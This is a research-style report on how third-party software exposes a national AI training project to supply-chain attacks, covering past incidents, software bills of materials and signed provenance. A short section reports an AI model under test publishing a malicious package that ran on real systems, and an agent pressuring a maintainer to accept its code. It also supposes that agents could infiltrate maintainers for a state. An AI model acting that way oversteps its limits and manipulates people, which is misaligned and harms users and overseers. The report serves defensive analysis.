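# Third-party software as a limit on securing a national AI project

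## What does a national AI project run that it did not write?

A national AI project is a frontier AI effort that a state runs, funds or protects as a matter of national security. "Frontier" means at or near the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Such a project trains its models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). Its training stack is all the software it uses for this, from device firmware, drivers and the operating system up to the script a researcher writes to describe the model. The project's staff write a thin layer at the top. Chip makers, server makers, software companies, competing AI laboratories and unpaid volunteers write the rest, and they keep sending updates.

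A state that wants to steal or sabotage a rival's model can therefore tamper with software that the rival trusts and installs, without having to get past its guards and firewalls. Security engineers call this a supply-chain compromise. A project's exposure depends on what software it runs, who can change that software and how often it changes.

### The efforts that come nearest

No government appears to have announced a frontier training run of its own by the end of 2026. The United States has two programmes with some of the features of such a project. President Trump's November 2025 executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and told the Department of Energy to build a platform of supercomputers and secure cloud machines for training scientific foundation models. Under Section 3(b), the Energy Secretary must meet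 security requirements that include "supply chain security", but the section gives no method or deadline.

A year later, about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and industry another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and the like, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. So Genesis is partly a customer of the frontier companies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 297 projects in the first year under AI for science. Congress had not settled funding for 2027, and both chambers had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office.

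The other American programme is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It will commission a risk report and build a system for AI companies to report breaches and hacks. This work begins state protection of private laboratories, but none of the task force's announced work involves training a model.

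China's leading laboratories are companies too. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* describes DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as unprofitable firms that must keep releasing models to raise money. The state is more visibly involved in the supply of chips. It backs the foundry SMIC and has effectively blocked imports of one NVIDIA chip to push firms towards domestic ones. The terms "infrastructural statecraft" and "managed pluralism", used in Yu's *China’s Approach to AI* (2026), describe this arrangement better than the idea of one central project does.

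The most useful case is Apertus, an open language model that Swiss public institutions trained on Alps, a national supercomputer. The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), lists Alps among the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes, layer by layer, what the training run needed. A secret project on NVIDIA hardware would need much the same, although Apertus was neither secret nor at the frontier. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its production run took about three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours. Four of the paper's authors work for NVIDIA or for HPE, which built Alps.

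### One training job, from the script down

The training script is at the top and contains the model's design and the schedule of the run. The Apertus team started with a copy of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's code for splitting a large model across many GPUs, and developed it separately.

The script calls a framework, usually PyTorch or Google's JAX. The framework turns the description of a model into long sequences of arithmetic on arrays and works out how each parameter should change after each batch of data. A compiler then translates those sequences into GPU kernels, the small programs that the processor executes. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, generates many of its kernels when the job starts. Some of the code that runs on the GPU was therefore not written by a person and is not in any repository. The compiler can also fail to produce working code. The Swiss team's job would not run with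 some versions of the container image because torch.compile could not handle xIELU, a mathematical function the team had adopted for the model. Engineers at the supercomputing centre wrote a GPU kernel by hand instead, and then made it about 20% faster.

For standard operations such as multiplying matrices, the framework uses CUDA libraries that NVIDIA supplies already compiled. NVIDIA's NCCL library moves data between GPUs so that thousands of them can apply the same updates to the model. These libraries run on top of the GPU driver, which passes all work to the GPU, and the driver runs on the Linux operating system.

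Most of the upper layers come in a container image, a package of files meant to make a job run the same way on every machine. Apertus ran in images derived from one that NVIDIA publishes with PyTorch included. When a container starts on Alps, the platform inserts the host machine's CUDA driver libraries and network library, because the job could not otherwise use the hardware at full speed. The job therefore runs on a mixture of software from the image and the host. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) add in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an image may itself be built from several earlier images, so no single manifest lists everything inside it.

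A scheduler, here Slurm, decides which machines a job gets and starts it on all of them. The GPUs, network cards, drives and server boards also contain firmware, which is software that runs below the operating system or alongside it.

| Layer | Who owns or leads it | Is the source public? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training script (Megatron-LM fork) | The project, on NVIDIA's base | Yes for Apertus; a secret project would keep its own part closed | Project staff, and NVIDIA through any later code they merge |
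| Framework (PyTorch, JAX) | PyTorch Foundation; Google | Yes | Maintainers, who accept proposals from anyone |
| Kernel compiler (Triton, XLA) | Triton began as doctoral research at Harvard, and OpenAI later took it up; Google began XLA | Yes, though its output is new on each machine | Maintainers |
| CUDA mathematics libraries | NVIDIA | Mostly not | NVIDIA |
| NCCL | NVIDIA | Yes | NVIDIA; a user can also build a modified copy |
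| GPU driver | NVIDIA | In part | NVIDIA |
| Linux | Kernel maintainers and the companies that package it | Yes | Maintainers and packagers |
| Container image | NVIDIA, plus whoever adds to it | Mixed | NVIDIA, the project and the author of every package inside |
| Slurm | SchedMD, which NVIDIA bought in December 2025 | Yes | SchedMD; a site can also modify its copy |
| Firmware | Makers of the chips, cards and servers | Mostly not | The maker, who usually signs each update |

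The United States can at least treat NVIDIA as a domestic company under its own law, but for Switzerland or China it is a foreign one. The software in the open-source rows belongs to no state. Anyone may read its source code, and many strangers can propose changes to it. Public source code gives less assurance than it might seem to, because most users install a compiled file that somebody else built from it.

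These layers also interfere with one another without any attacker. Coles and colleagues, using up to 4,096 GPUs, encountered faults that involved the drivers, Linux, the network and the storage together. They had too many combinations of versions to test them all, so they monitored a representative subset.

### How a stranger's code gets in

A dependency is software that a program needs and that someone else wrote. PyTorch, for instance, needs Jinja2, a library that web developers use to fill in page templates and that PyTorch's compiler uses to fill in templates for GPU kernels. Jinja2 needs MarkupSafe, a small library that makes text safe to put on a web page. MarkupSafe is therefore a transitive dependency of PyTorch, which means a dependency of a dependency. An engineer who installs PyTorch to train a secret model also installs MarkupSafe, very likely without having heard of it.

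The installer normally fetches all this from PyPI, the public package registry for Python, where upstream developers (the people who supply a piece of software and its updates) upload new versions whenever they like. Jinja2 requires MarkupSafe 2.0 or later. If MarkupSafe's maintainers, or someone who has stolen their credentials, upload a new version tonight, a fresh installation tomorrow can pick it up even though nobody at the project, PyTorch or Jinja2 has changed any code. Once a job loads MarkupSafe, the library has the same rights as the rest of the job, although it only escapes special characters, such as angle brackets.

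Dependency chains get long. Cesarano and Monperrus traced the dependencies of 48 open-source AI projects and found 11,508 packages. Updates can also reach many users at once through a shared container image. When NVIDIA patches its PyTorch image, the environment changes for every job that inherits the new version.

### Bugs, backdoors and the damage they can do

Third-party software can contain bugs, which are accidental mistakes that an attacker finds, and backdoors, which an attacker plants. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) gives examples of both from AI frameworks. Researchers found accidental errors in the automated build system of TensorFlow, Google's older framework, that would have let an outsider produce malicious releases. In late 2022, an attacker uploaded to PyPI a malicious package called torchtriton, the name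 of a genuine component of PyTorch's nightly test builds. The installer gave the public copy priority over the genuine one, and the fake collected user names, system settings and personal files and sent them out.

The distinction between bugs and backdoors matters because the defenses against them conflict. Anyone, including the defender, can find a bug, and a prompt update usually removes it. Whoever plants a backdoor knows where it is, has had time to disguise it, and often relies on an update to deliver it. Installing every update immediately therefore fixes bugs sooner but also lets backdoors in sooner, and waiting delays both. The distinction is not always clear. A careful attacker would write a backdoor that looks like an honest mistake, and the TensorFlow errors were bugs that someone could have used to plant backdoors.

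Either sort of flaw can serve theft, stoppage or silent corruption, and a defender should keep these apart.

Theft means copying out the model's parameters, the training code or the research behind them. At two bytes per parameter, a model of 70 billion parameters fills about 140 gigabytes, which the Swiss centre's outside connection of 400 gigabits per second could carry in about three seconds at full rate. A thief who wanted to stay unnoticed would go far slower. But any theft needs a path out of the building, which the defender can try to block.

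Malicious code can delay the project without a way to send data out, by crashing the job or slowing it. Staff will notice a crash immediately, but a slowdown is harder to interpret. The early production runs of Apertus varied a good deal in speed for innocent reasons, and a deliberate slowdown could have passed for one more fault in the network or the storage.

Silent corruption means that the job finishes, but the model is worse than it should be or behaves in a way that somebody else chose. Ordinary software checks help least against this harm. With conventional software, a suspicious user can rebuild the program from its source and compare the two files. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for a trained model because the order in which GPUs finish their work varies, which changes the rounding errors, and the differences compound over millions of steps. Two runs on the same machines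 therefore give different parameters even when nobody has tampered with either. A legitimate driver update can also shift the result. If a model performs poorly, the project may never learn whether the cause was the recipe, the data, bad luck or an enemy. The argument that rival states will deter each other by sabotage depends on stoppage or corruption working reliably.

### List, isolate, audit, replace

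A state has four options for code that it did not write, and any serious plan would combine them. The first is to list every component and its version. The project needs this list to tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects it, though the list does not itself stop attacks. A complete list is harder to keep when users bring their own software. Alps is a mild example. The centre that runs it let researchers bring their own containers, which was sensible for open science because the tools change too quickly for a centrally maintained set.

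A project can isolate the code by cutting the cluster's outside connections and admitting only chosen packages. This should work best against theft. It does much less against a corrupted library that is already inside and can work without outside communication. Isolation would also be a large change from normal practice. During the Apertus project, web crawling from inside the Swiss centre was so heavy that outside internet providers took it for a possible attack. An isolated project would still have to bring in data and updates some other way.

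A national AI project can audit third-party code by reading it and testing it for bugs and backdoors. That takes skilled people, and NVIDIA and the firmware makers don't publish the source code for much of what they ship.

A project can also replace the code with its own, or with code from a supplier it controls. The Swiss engineers did this for a single kernel, which they wrote by hand. DeepSeek is attempting a far bigger replacement. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the company is moving its libraries from CUDA to CANN, the open-source software for Huawei's AI chips. Replacing code removes a supplier's possible backdoors, but the new code will have bugs of its own, and fewer outsiders will have used it long enough to find them.

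All four options take time, and the code keeps changing. An audit of one version of PyTorch provides only limited evidence about the next, and the same is true of each package PyTorch depends on. A project can freeze its versions to give the auditors a fixed target, but it then keeps every bug that the rest of the world learns about and fixes in the meantime, unless its staff apply those fixes to the frozen versions by hand.

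Competition further shortens the time available for an audit. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese model-makers were until recently about six months behind American ones. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of three to six months for openly released models, many of them Chinese, and says the gap could grow to nine. These are rough figures for models, and a software freeze would not halt all progress. But a state with a six-month lead could expect to be behind when it began training if it first waited twelve months for an audit. If it trains during the audit instead, the model depends on code that nobody has finished checking.

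## How have attackers reached AI developers through third-party code?

A developer writes the source code, a build machine turns it into a package, an account publishes the package on a registry, and an installer on the user's machine fetches it by name. Attackers have broken in at each of these steps. When they got an installer to fetch the wrong package or stole a publishing account, somebody usually noticed within hours or days. Attackers who got further upstream, by compromising a build machine or becoming a maintainer, have stayed hidden for weeks or months.

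### The installer took the wrong package

The torchtriton attack worked without a break-in because pip, Python's standard installer, gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's own download site. People who used pip to install PyTorch's nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 got the fake torchtriton package from PyPI. PyTorch learned of the attack on the afternoon of 30 December and published a warning the next day.

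The malicious program read SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent this data out inside encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that turn an internet name into a numerical address. A cluster that blocked web traffic but let its machines query outside DNS servers could still have leaked the data. The program skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, so it could not have taken a large model's parameters. However, a stolen key might have let the attacker return and take them.

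The attack probably did less damage than it could have. PyTorch's stable releases did not use the fake package. Even on the nightly builds, the program ran only if the user's code imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. PyTorch's developers removed the affected builds, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. That fix protects only PyTorch, and any organisation whose installer checks both a private package store and the public registry can have the same weakness, including a national AI project whose internal package names leak.

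### Stolen publishing credentials

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call the models of many AI companies through one interface. It often holds the passwords for all of them, which makes it attractive to thieves. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions on PyPI, using credentials they had obtained from a security tool.

The tool was Trivy, a scanner made by the company Aqua that checks software for known flaws. Aqua had disclosed an earlier breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, Aqua thinks the attacker may have copied the new credentials during that time, using a token (a string of characters that serves as a password for software) that still worked. On 19 March the attackers, a criminal group called TeamPCP, released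 a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in automated builds, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), so a project that requested an older version by its label could still get the malicious code. The same group breached Checkmarx, another security company, on 23 March.

LiteLLM's release system routinely ran the scanner Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three faults in their set-up: all stages of the release shared one environment, that environment held long-lived publishing passwords, and Trivy was not pinned to a specific version. Trivy, and anyone who controlled it, could therefore read the passwords.

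Luck played a large part in the discovery. The second poisoned version went up at 10:52 UTC, and six minutes later a code editor on a laptop at FutureSearch, an AI research company, downloaded it because another tool depended on LiteLLM. The laptop froze, and the engineer Callum McMahon investigated with an AI coding assistant. FutureSearch (2026) published the transcript. The malware ran every time Python started, and each run started Python again, so copies multiplied until the laptop ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* calls this an unintended side effect. Without this bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The attackers also seem to have tried to suppress the warning. An update in FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says the project owner's account closed the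 public bug report while hundreds of bots filled it with spam.

Accounts differ on how long the poisoned versions were available and how many times they were downloaded. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, starting when the first poisoned version appeared at 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

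PyPI's figures deserve the most weight, because its staff run the registry and handled the quarantine, which stops installers from fetching a package. They received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. If all three accounts start from the same upload, the shorter times would put the quarantine before that first report. With the upload at 10:39, PyPI's figures put the report at about 11:58 and the quarantine at about 13:11. Most of the difference between the download counts comes from the length of the window, since FutureSearch's count works out to roughly 1,000 downloads a minute and PyPI's to roughly 780. LiteLLM's advice to users was more cautious than its own estimate, since it treated installations up to 16:00 as suspect.

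Download counts overstate the number of victims because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the download rate does show how many users install the newest version. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no pinned version, meaning the user had not specified an exact release. Many people also installed LiteLLM unknowingly, because other software they used required it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, and the version requirements of 88% of them allowed the poisoned versions. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected because its developers had pinned its dependencies.

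### Each theft pays for the next

The LiteLLM malware collected cloud passwords, SSH keys and other credentials from every machine it reached. Some of those machines belong to people who publish packages, so attackers can use the stolen credentials to add malware to those packages and steal more. The same campaign reached telnyx, a library for telephone and messaging services, whose poisoned release stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes.

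Shai-Hulud automates this cycle. It is a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it mainly attacks npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. After stealing a developer's publishing credentials, it looks up the other packages the developer controls and tries to publish infected versions of them. A wave on 11 May 2026 produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM (2026). One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, the library that customers of the French AI company Mistral use to call its models.

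On 8 October the worm appeared in a package from Tensorlake, whose platform runs AI agents in isolated environments. Developers install the package on their own machines, outside those environments, so the isolation did not protect them. Researchers caught the release about 11 minutes after it appeared. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that cancelling a stolen token during cleanup could, under some conditions, trigger code designed to wipe the victim's home directory.

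A national AI project could easily do without LiteLLM or Mistral's library on its training cluster, but it would be harder to do without PyTorch Lightning, which attackers compromised in spring 2026. PyTorch Lightning manages the training loop for PyTorch users, so malicious code in it would run inside the training job.

Large companies have had the same problem. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python toolkit for building AI agents. Three security companies detected them. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) reports that PyPI blocked the first version after 31 minutes. The block evidently did not remove the attacker's ability to publish, because they uploaded the second version two minutes later. It stayed up for about eight minutes.

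The attacker collected little data, and TechRadar estimated only about 150 downloads. The stolen data went to a free public website that stores a limited number of messages, and *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) puts the number captured at no more than 50. Any of those messages could still contain working passwords. The malware also requested new access tokens from Microsoft's cloud, as *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains. Changing stored passwords therefore does not fully solve the problem, because an attacker who can request new tokens does not need the old passwords.

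How the attacker got the right to publish has not been confirmed. Microsoft's public source code contained no trace of the malicious versions, which suggests that the attacker built them elsewhere and uploaded them directly. Microsoft closed the source repository as a precaution, and ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that at the end of November the company could not say when the repository would reopen. LiteLLM's developers had paused releases for several days in March. This kind of disruption might be enough for a rival that only wanted to slow a project down, since every user of a compromised package has to rebuild machines, replace credentials and wait for the next safe update.

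### An attacker used the real release process

LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process after March, isolating its stages from one another, adopting short-lived publishing credentials and starting to sign their container images. On 21 October, the new process "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, as LiteLLM later put it.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the attack to a mistake at LiteLLM, based on the company's own investigation. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to the platform where the company ran its AI coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

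On 10 October, an attacker used it. To let the agents propose changes, the platform held a token for GitHub, the site where LiteLLM and most other open-source projects keep their source code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted what it could do. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens and deleted the records of those runs within minutes. There was no further visible activity for 11 days.

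On the morning of the 21st, the attacker overrode the protections on the code and pointed the release system at a copy of the repository whose name differed only by an extra hyphen. The attacker then used one engineer's stolen token to start the release and the other engineer's to approve it.

This would not normally have been enough, because a release needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. But earlier the same week, the company had relaxed that rule to let any two engineers approve a release, because it wanted to ship bug fixes more often. A national AI project in a race would be under the same pressure, and probably more.

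PyPI published the malicious version at 11:39 UTC. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it 27 minutes later, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. The poisoned container images stayed available until 14:20. Head Topics' *LiteLLM 해킹 사고, AI 연동 도구 공급망 보건의 위험성 증대* cites the security firm Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The article gives the wrong date for the incident, so the number is rough at best.

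LiteLLM's own system had signed the images, so a user who checked the signature would presumably have seen nothing wrong. A signed record of which repository the code came from might have exposed the extra hyphen.

### SolarWinds and xz

Credential thieves target many victims and expect to lose access soon. Two older attacks are closer to what a state would do against a rival's AI project, though neither was aimed at AI developers in particular.

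SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Russian intelligence officers entered its systems in 2019 and placed a program on the machine that built Orion. Whenever a build began, the program replaced one source file with a malicious version and restored the original afterwards, so an engineer who read the source code would have found it clean. SolarWinds signed the compromised software and began sending it to customers as an ordinary update in March 2020.

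About 18,000 customers received the malicious update. According to the White House, the attackers broke further into only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. For the other customers, the malware did little that anyone could have noticed. The malware also waited up to two weeks after installation before acting, which made it harder to connect with the update. The security company FireEye discovered the attack in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools, about nine months after the update began circulating. In April 2021, the United States and Britain attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

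The xz attacker got the authority to publish releases from the project's founder, and so did not need to break into a build machine. xz is a set of compression tools that almost every Linux system includes, and in 2021 it depended largely on one volunteer, Lasse Collin. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. In 2022, other accounts, which most investigators think belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to take on another maintainer. Jia Tan gradually became a maintainer, and in February 2024 released version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor.

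The backdoor affected some Linux systems whose remote login service loaded the xz library. It would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on them remotely. Jia Tan had hidden the malicious code in what appeared to be test data. The instructions that activated it were in the release package but not in the public repository, so a reviewer who read only the repository would have missed them.

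Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks later. While measuring a database's speed, he noticed that remote logins used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than usual. The malicious versions had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, but not the stable editions that most servers run. No government has publicly said who Jia Tan was. Jia Tan worked for more than two years without visible income, which suggests that a state was responsible but does not prove it.

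A project that reads every change to its dependencies would still find this sort of attack difficult to catch. Jia Tan's earlier contributions were mostly genuine, and reviewers normally give a familiar maintainer the benefit of the doubt. The usual advice to wait a few days before installing a new release would not have helped either, because the backdoor went undetected for longer than any normal waiting period, and SolarWinds' customers would have had to wait nine months.

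### AI agents have begun to do it too

In 2026, AI models under test caused similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that one of its models had published a malicious package on PyPI during a misconfigured security evaluation. The package ran on 15 real systems, according to Anadolu Agency. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that an agent under test had pressed a maintainer to accept its code.

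No rival state directed these agents, and both incidents became public because the testers reported them. But the second incident resembles the part of the xz operation that took the most human time. If agents can write useful patches and argue with volunteers for months, a state could try to win the trust of many maintainers at once with little more effort than Jia Tan put into one.

### Why the known cases are a poor sample

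Most of the attacks from 2026 look like crime, and they were easy to notice. The thieves took any credentials they could find from anyone who installed the package. Security companies scan new uploads for this sort of code, which helps explain why they caught some releases in October and November within about half an hour. These times are good evidence of how quickly defenders catch careless credential theft, but little evidence of how they would fare against an attacker who targets one laboratory with code that does nothing anywhere else.

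Selecting a target in this way is not difficult. According to Help Net Security, researchers at the security company Aikido found that TeamPCP, besides stealing credentials, had deployed code that wipes machines if they are in Iran. If a criminal group can make its code act only in one country, an intelligence service can surely restrict its code to one cluster.

The known cases also include only attacks that somebody noticed, and several were found through attackers' mistakes. McMahon's laptop froze because of a bug in the malware, and Freund happened to be measuring login times. Nobody can count the attacks in which the attacker made no such mistake. SolarWinds and xz are the better guide to quiet attacks, but two cases are too few to estimate how common such attacks are.

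None of these attacks is known to have taken a frontier model's parameters or altered a training run. This is only limited reassurance, because most of the malware looked for passwords on developers' laptops and build machines and was not designed to do either, and the owners of a silently corrupted run might never have recognised it as an attack.

The table lists the main cases by entry point and gives the time from release to removal, or to discovery for Tensorlake, SolarWinds and xz.

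| Entry point | Case | Time | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same name on the public registry | torchtriton, December 2022 | Up to 5 days | PyTorch learned of the fake package on 30 December |
| Publishing credentials, stolen through a security scanner | LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | A bug in the malware froze an engineer's laptop |
| Publishing credentials, stolen in the same campaign | telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine |
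| Malicious release linked to a self-spreading worm | Tensorlake, October 2026 | About 11 minutes | Researchers identified the release |
| Publishing rights, obtained by unknown means | Microsoft agent-framework, November 2026 | 31 minutes, then about 8 | Three security companies caught the two versions |
| Release system, redirected to a look-alike repository | LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | A researcher at Upwind reported it |
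| Build machine | SolarWinds, 2020 | About 9 months | FireEye investigated a break-in of its own |
| Maintainer | xz, 2024 | About 5 weeks | An engineer looked into slow logins |

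## Can a project know exactly what software it runs?

After PyPI blocks a poisoned package, everyone who uses the registry has to find out whether they installed it. A national AI project with a complete list of its software could check within minutes. Without that list, its engineers would have to search every machine and container image. Current tools can list the package files a project installs, but they cannot reliably list all the code inside them.

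### What a software bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Most developers write SBOMs in one of two open formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, which hold much the same information. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 13 other countries, sets out what the list should contain. It should give each component's name, version, producer, licence, identifier and cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It should also show which components need which others, and who made the list, with what tool and at what stage.

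The evidence available to a tool depends on the stage at which it runs. Before a build, it can read only the files where developers declare dependencies. During the build, it can record what the build system actually uses. Afterwards, a scanner can search the finished package or container image, but it may not recognise code that a compiler has turned into machine instructions.

A simplified entry for one version of PyTorch might look like this. The file is a wheel, Python's format for ready-to-install packages.

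| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | torch |
| Version | 2.8.0 |
| Identifier | pkg:pypi/torch@2.8.0 |
| Licence | BSD-3-Clause |
| Hash (SHA-256) | 64 characters that identify this exact file |
| Depends on | Jinja2, SymPy, NetworkX, Triton, NVIDIA's cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL packages, and others |

This entry is correct but incomplete. PyTorch's source code includes copies of dozens of other projects, such as libraries for fast arithmetic, and the build compiles many of them into a few large binary files. A tool that reads package metadata will miss them, because the package manager never installed them separately. The wheel also contains prebuilt binaries from other sources, including a GNU library that spreads work across processor cores.

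Some of the code that runs is not in the wheel. PyTorch loads the GPU driver's library from the host machine, and torch.compile generates new kernels after the job starts. On Alps, the platform inserts host libraries into each container, so an SBOM of the container image would omit them. The SBOM would list NVIDIA's closed packages by name, version and hash, but the customer cannot see what NVIDIA built them from.

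CISA recommends giving copied code its own entry in a software bill of materials (SBOM), as if it were a separate local version of the original, but someone first has to know that a programmer copied it. A 2025 Python standard lets the people who build a wheel (a packaged Python library or program) put an SBOM inside it, which should help when they do.

The same gaps affect the count of 11,508 packages in 48 AI projects. Cesarano and Monperrus included only the direct dependencies of C and C++ components, although much of PyTorch's fastest code is in C++. They also left out GPU drivers that load at run time. The true number is therefore higher.

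### How accurate the lists are

Even for ordinary packages, the tools make many mistakes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared SBOMs with lock files, which record the exact version of every dependency a package manager has chosen. For Rust projects, the generator Syft listed every dependency, and Trivy, the scanner attackers used to reach LiteLLM, listed 84%. For JavaScript projects, Syft listed 44% and Trivy 33%. Both produced an empty list when a project had no lock file.

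The results are also poor for Python, the language AI developers mostly use. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) tested four generators against lists made by hand. On average, GitHub's tool found 57% of the real components in the Python projects, and only 34% of what it listed was correct. It gave the right version for 22% of the real components it found. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) gives a much higher figure for versions, 67%, for GitHub's gh-sbom. The difference may come partly from how each study counted missing version numbers.

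The causes are mostly mundane. According to *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), the standards leave some behaviour undefined, so two tools can read the same file differently. Tools also fail to follow every dependency, or they scan a whole directory and include software that developers use only for testing and releases. A tool may miss a project's dependencies because the developer listed them in "install.txt" instead of the usual "requirements.txt".

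An attacker can also exploit these differences. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes "parser confusion" attacks, which could let someone manipulate what a generator lists.

CISA is more optimistic, and justifies one of its changes by saying that recipients can now expect SBOM data to be accurate. The measurements don't support this for Python or JavaScript. But they come from general-purpose tools run on other people's code, and a national AI project could do better by refusing software without a lock file, building the open-source parts itself and recording what goes into them. The security company Chainguard rebuilds PyTorch wheels this way, and its *This Shit is Hard* describes PyTorch as one of the hardest libraries to build. A project that did the same would have a nearly complete list of its open-source code,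 but would still know little about NVIDIA's code.

It would also have to keep the list secret. A complete SBOM would show a rival exactly which volunteers' projects to infiltrate.

### Signed records of where a file came from

An SBOM does not show whether the listed files are genuine. To check this, developers use provenance attestations, signed statements of how, where and from what source a file was built.

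The builder computes the file's hash and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature belongs to that exact file. An attestation adds a claim about the file. Many developers write attestations using a framework called in-toto. Each in-toto statement identifies a file by its hash, declares what type of claim it makes, and gives the details, such as which workflow built the file from which version of the source. A project can sign a record of each build step and check that each step used the previous one's output.

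SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard that grades how hard it is to forge a record of how software was built. SLSA's *Build* defines the levels. Level 1 only requires the record to exist, and forging one is trivial. At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, which protects against changes made after the build. A Level 3 platform must also keep builds from influencing one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. Forging a record should then take an attack "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries", but a rival's intelligence service is more capable than most.

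Long-lived signing keys are attractive to thieves, so the open-source service Sigstore avoids them. A build job proves its identity to Sigstore with a temporary token, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and signs the file. Sigstore then adds the signature to a public log that nobody is supposed to be able to rewrite. Developers can watch the log for signatures they did not make.

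PyPI uses Sigstore for its attestations, which link a file's hash to an identity such as a particular release workflow on GitHub. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* explains that the basic type protects a file against later changes, such as while it is stored on a mirror, and lets users notice when a project starts publishing from somewhere new. When PyPI announced the feature in November 2024, only 20 of the top 360 packages had attestations, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*.

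| Record | What a valid one shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with the key signed this exact file | Whether a thief had the key |
| Entry in Sigstore's log | Someone using this identity signed the file at this time | Whether it was the real owner |
| PyPI's basic attestation | An authorised publisher released the file | What happened inside the release workflow |
| SLSA Level 2 record | A named platform built the file from a named source | Whether an attacker interfered with the build |
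| SLSA Level 3 record | The same, on a platform that isolates its builds | Whether the source was malicious, or the platform itself compromised |

A secret project could check these records for the software it imports, but it could hardly log its own builds in public. It could run a private copy of Sigstore instead, but that log would have no outside observers, and an attacker who controlled the project's servers might be able to alter it.

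### Valid records for malicious files

A signature from a compromised build system still passes every check. In the wave of attacks on 11 May 2026, the worm's operators released 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, all with valid attestations. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attacker got malicious code into a cache that TanStack's release build later used, and that this code stole the build's temporary identity token and signed the files with it. The attestations gave the correct repository, workflow and platform, so a user who checked all three would have found nothing wrong.

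Some reports described these as Level 3 attestations, but npm's system reaches only Level 2. The SLSA organisation argues that a Level 3 platform would have stopped this attack. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion follows from the standard's rules, which forbid one build from poisoning another's cache. A simpler alarm might also have worked. Both release runs published packages and then failed, and anyone watching for that combination could have noticed within minutes.

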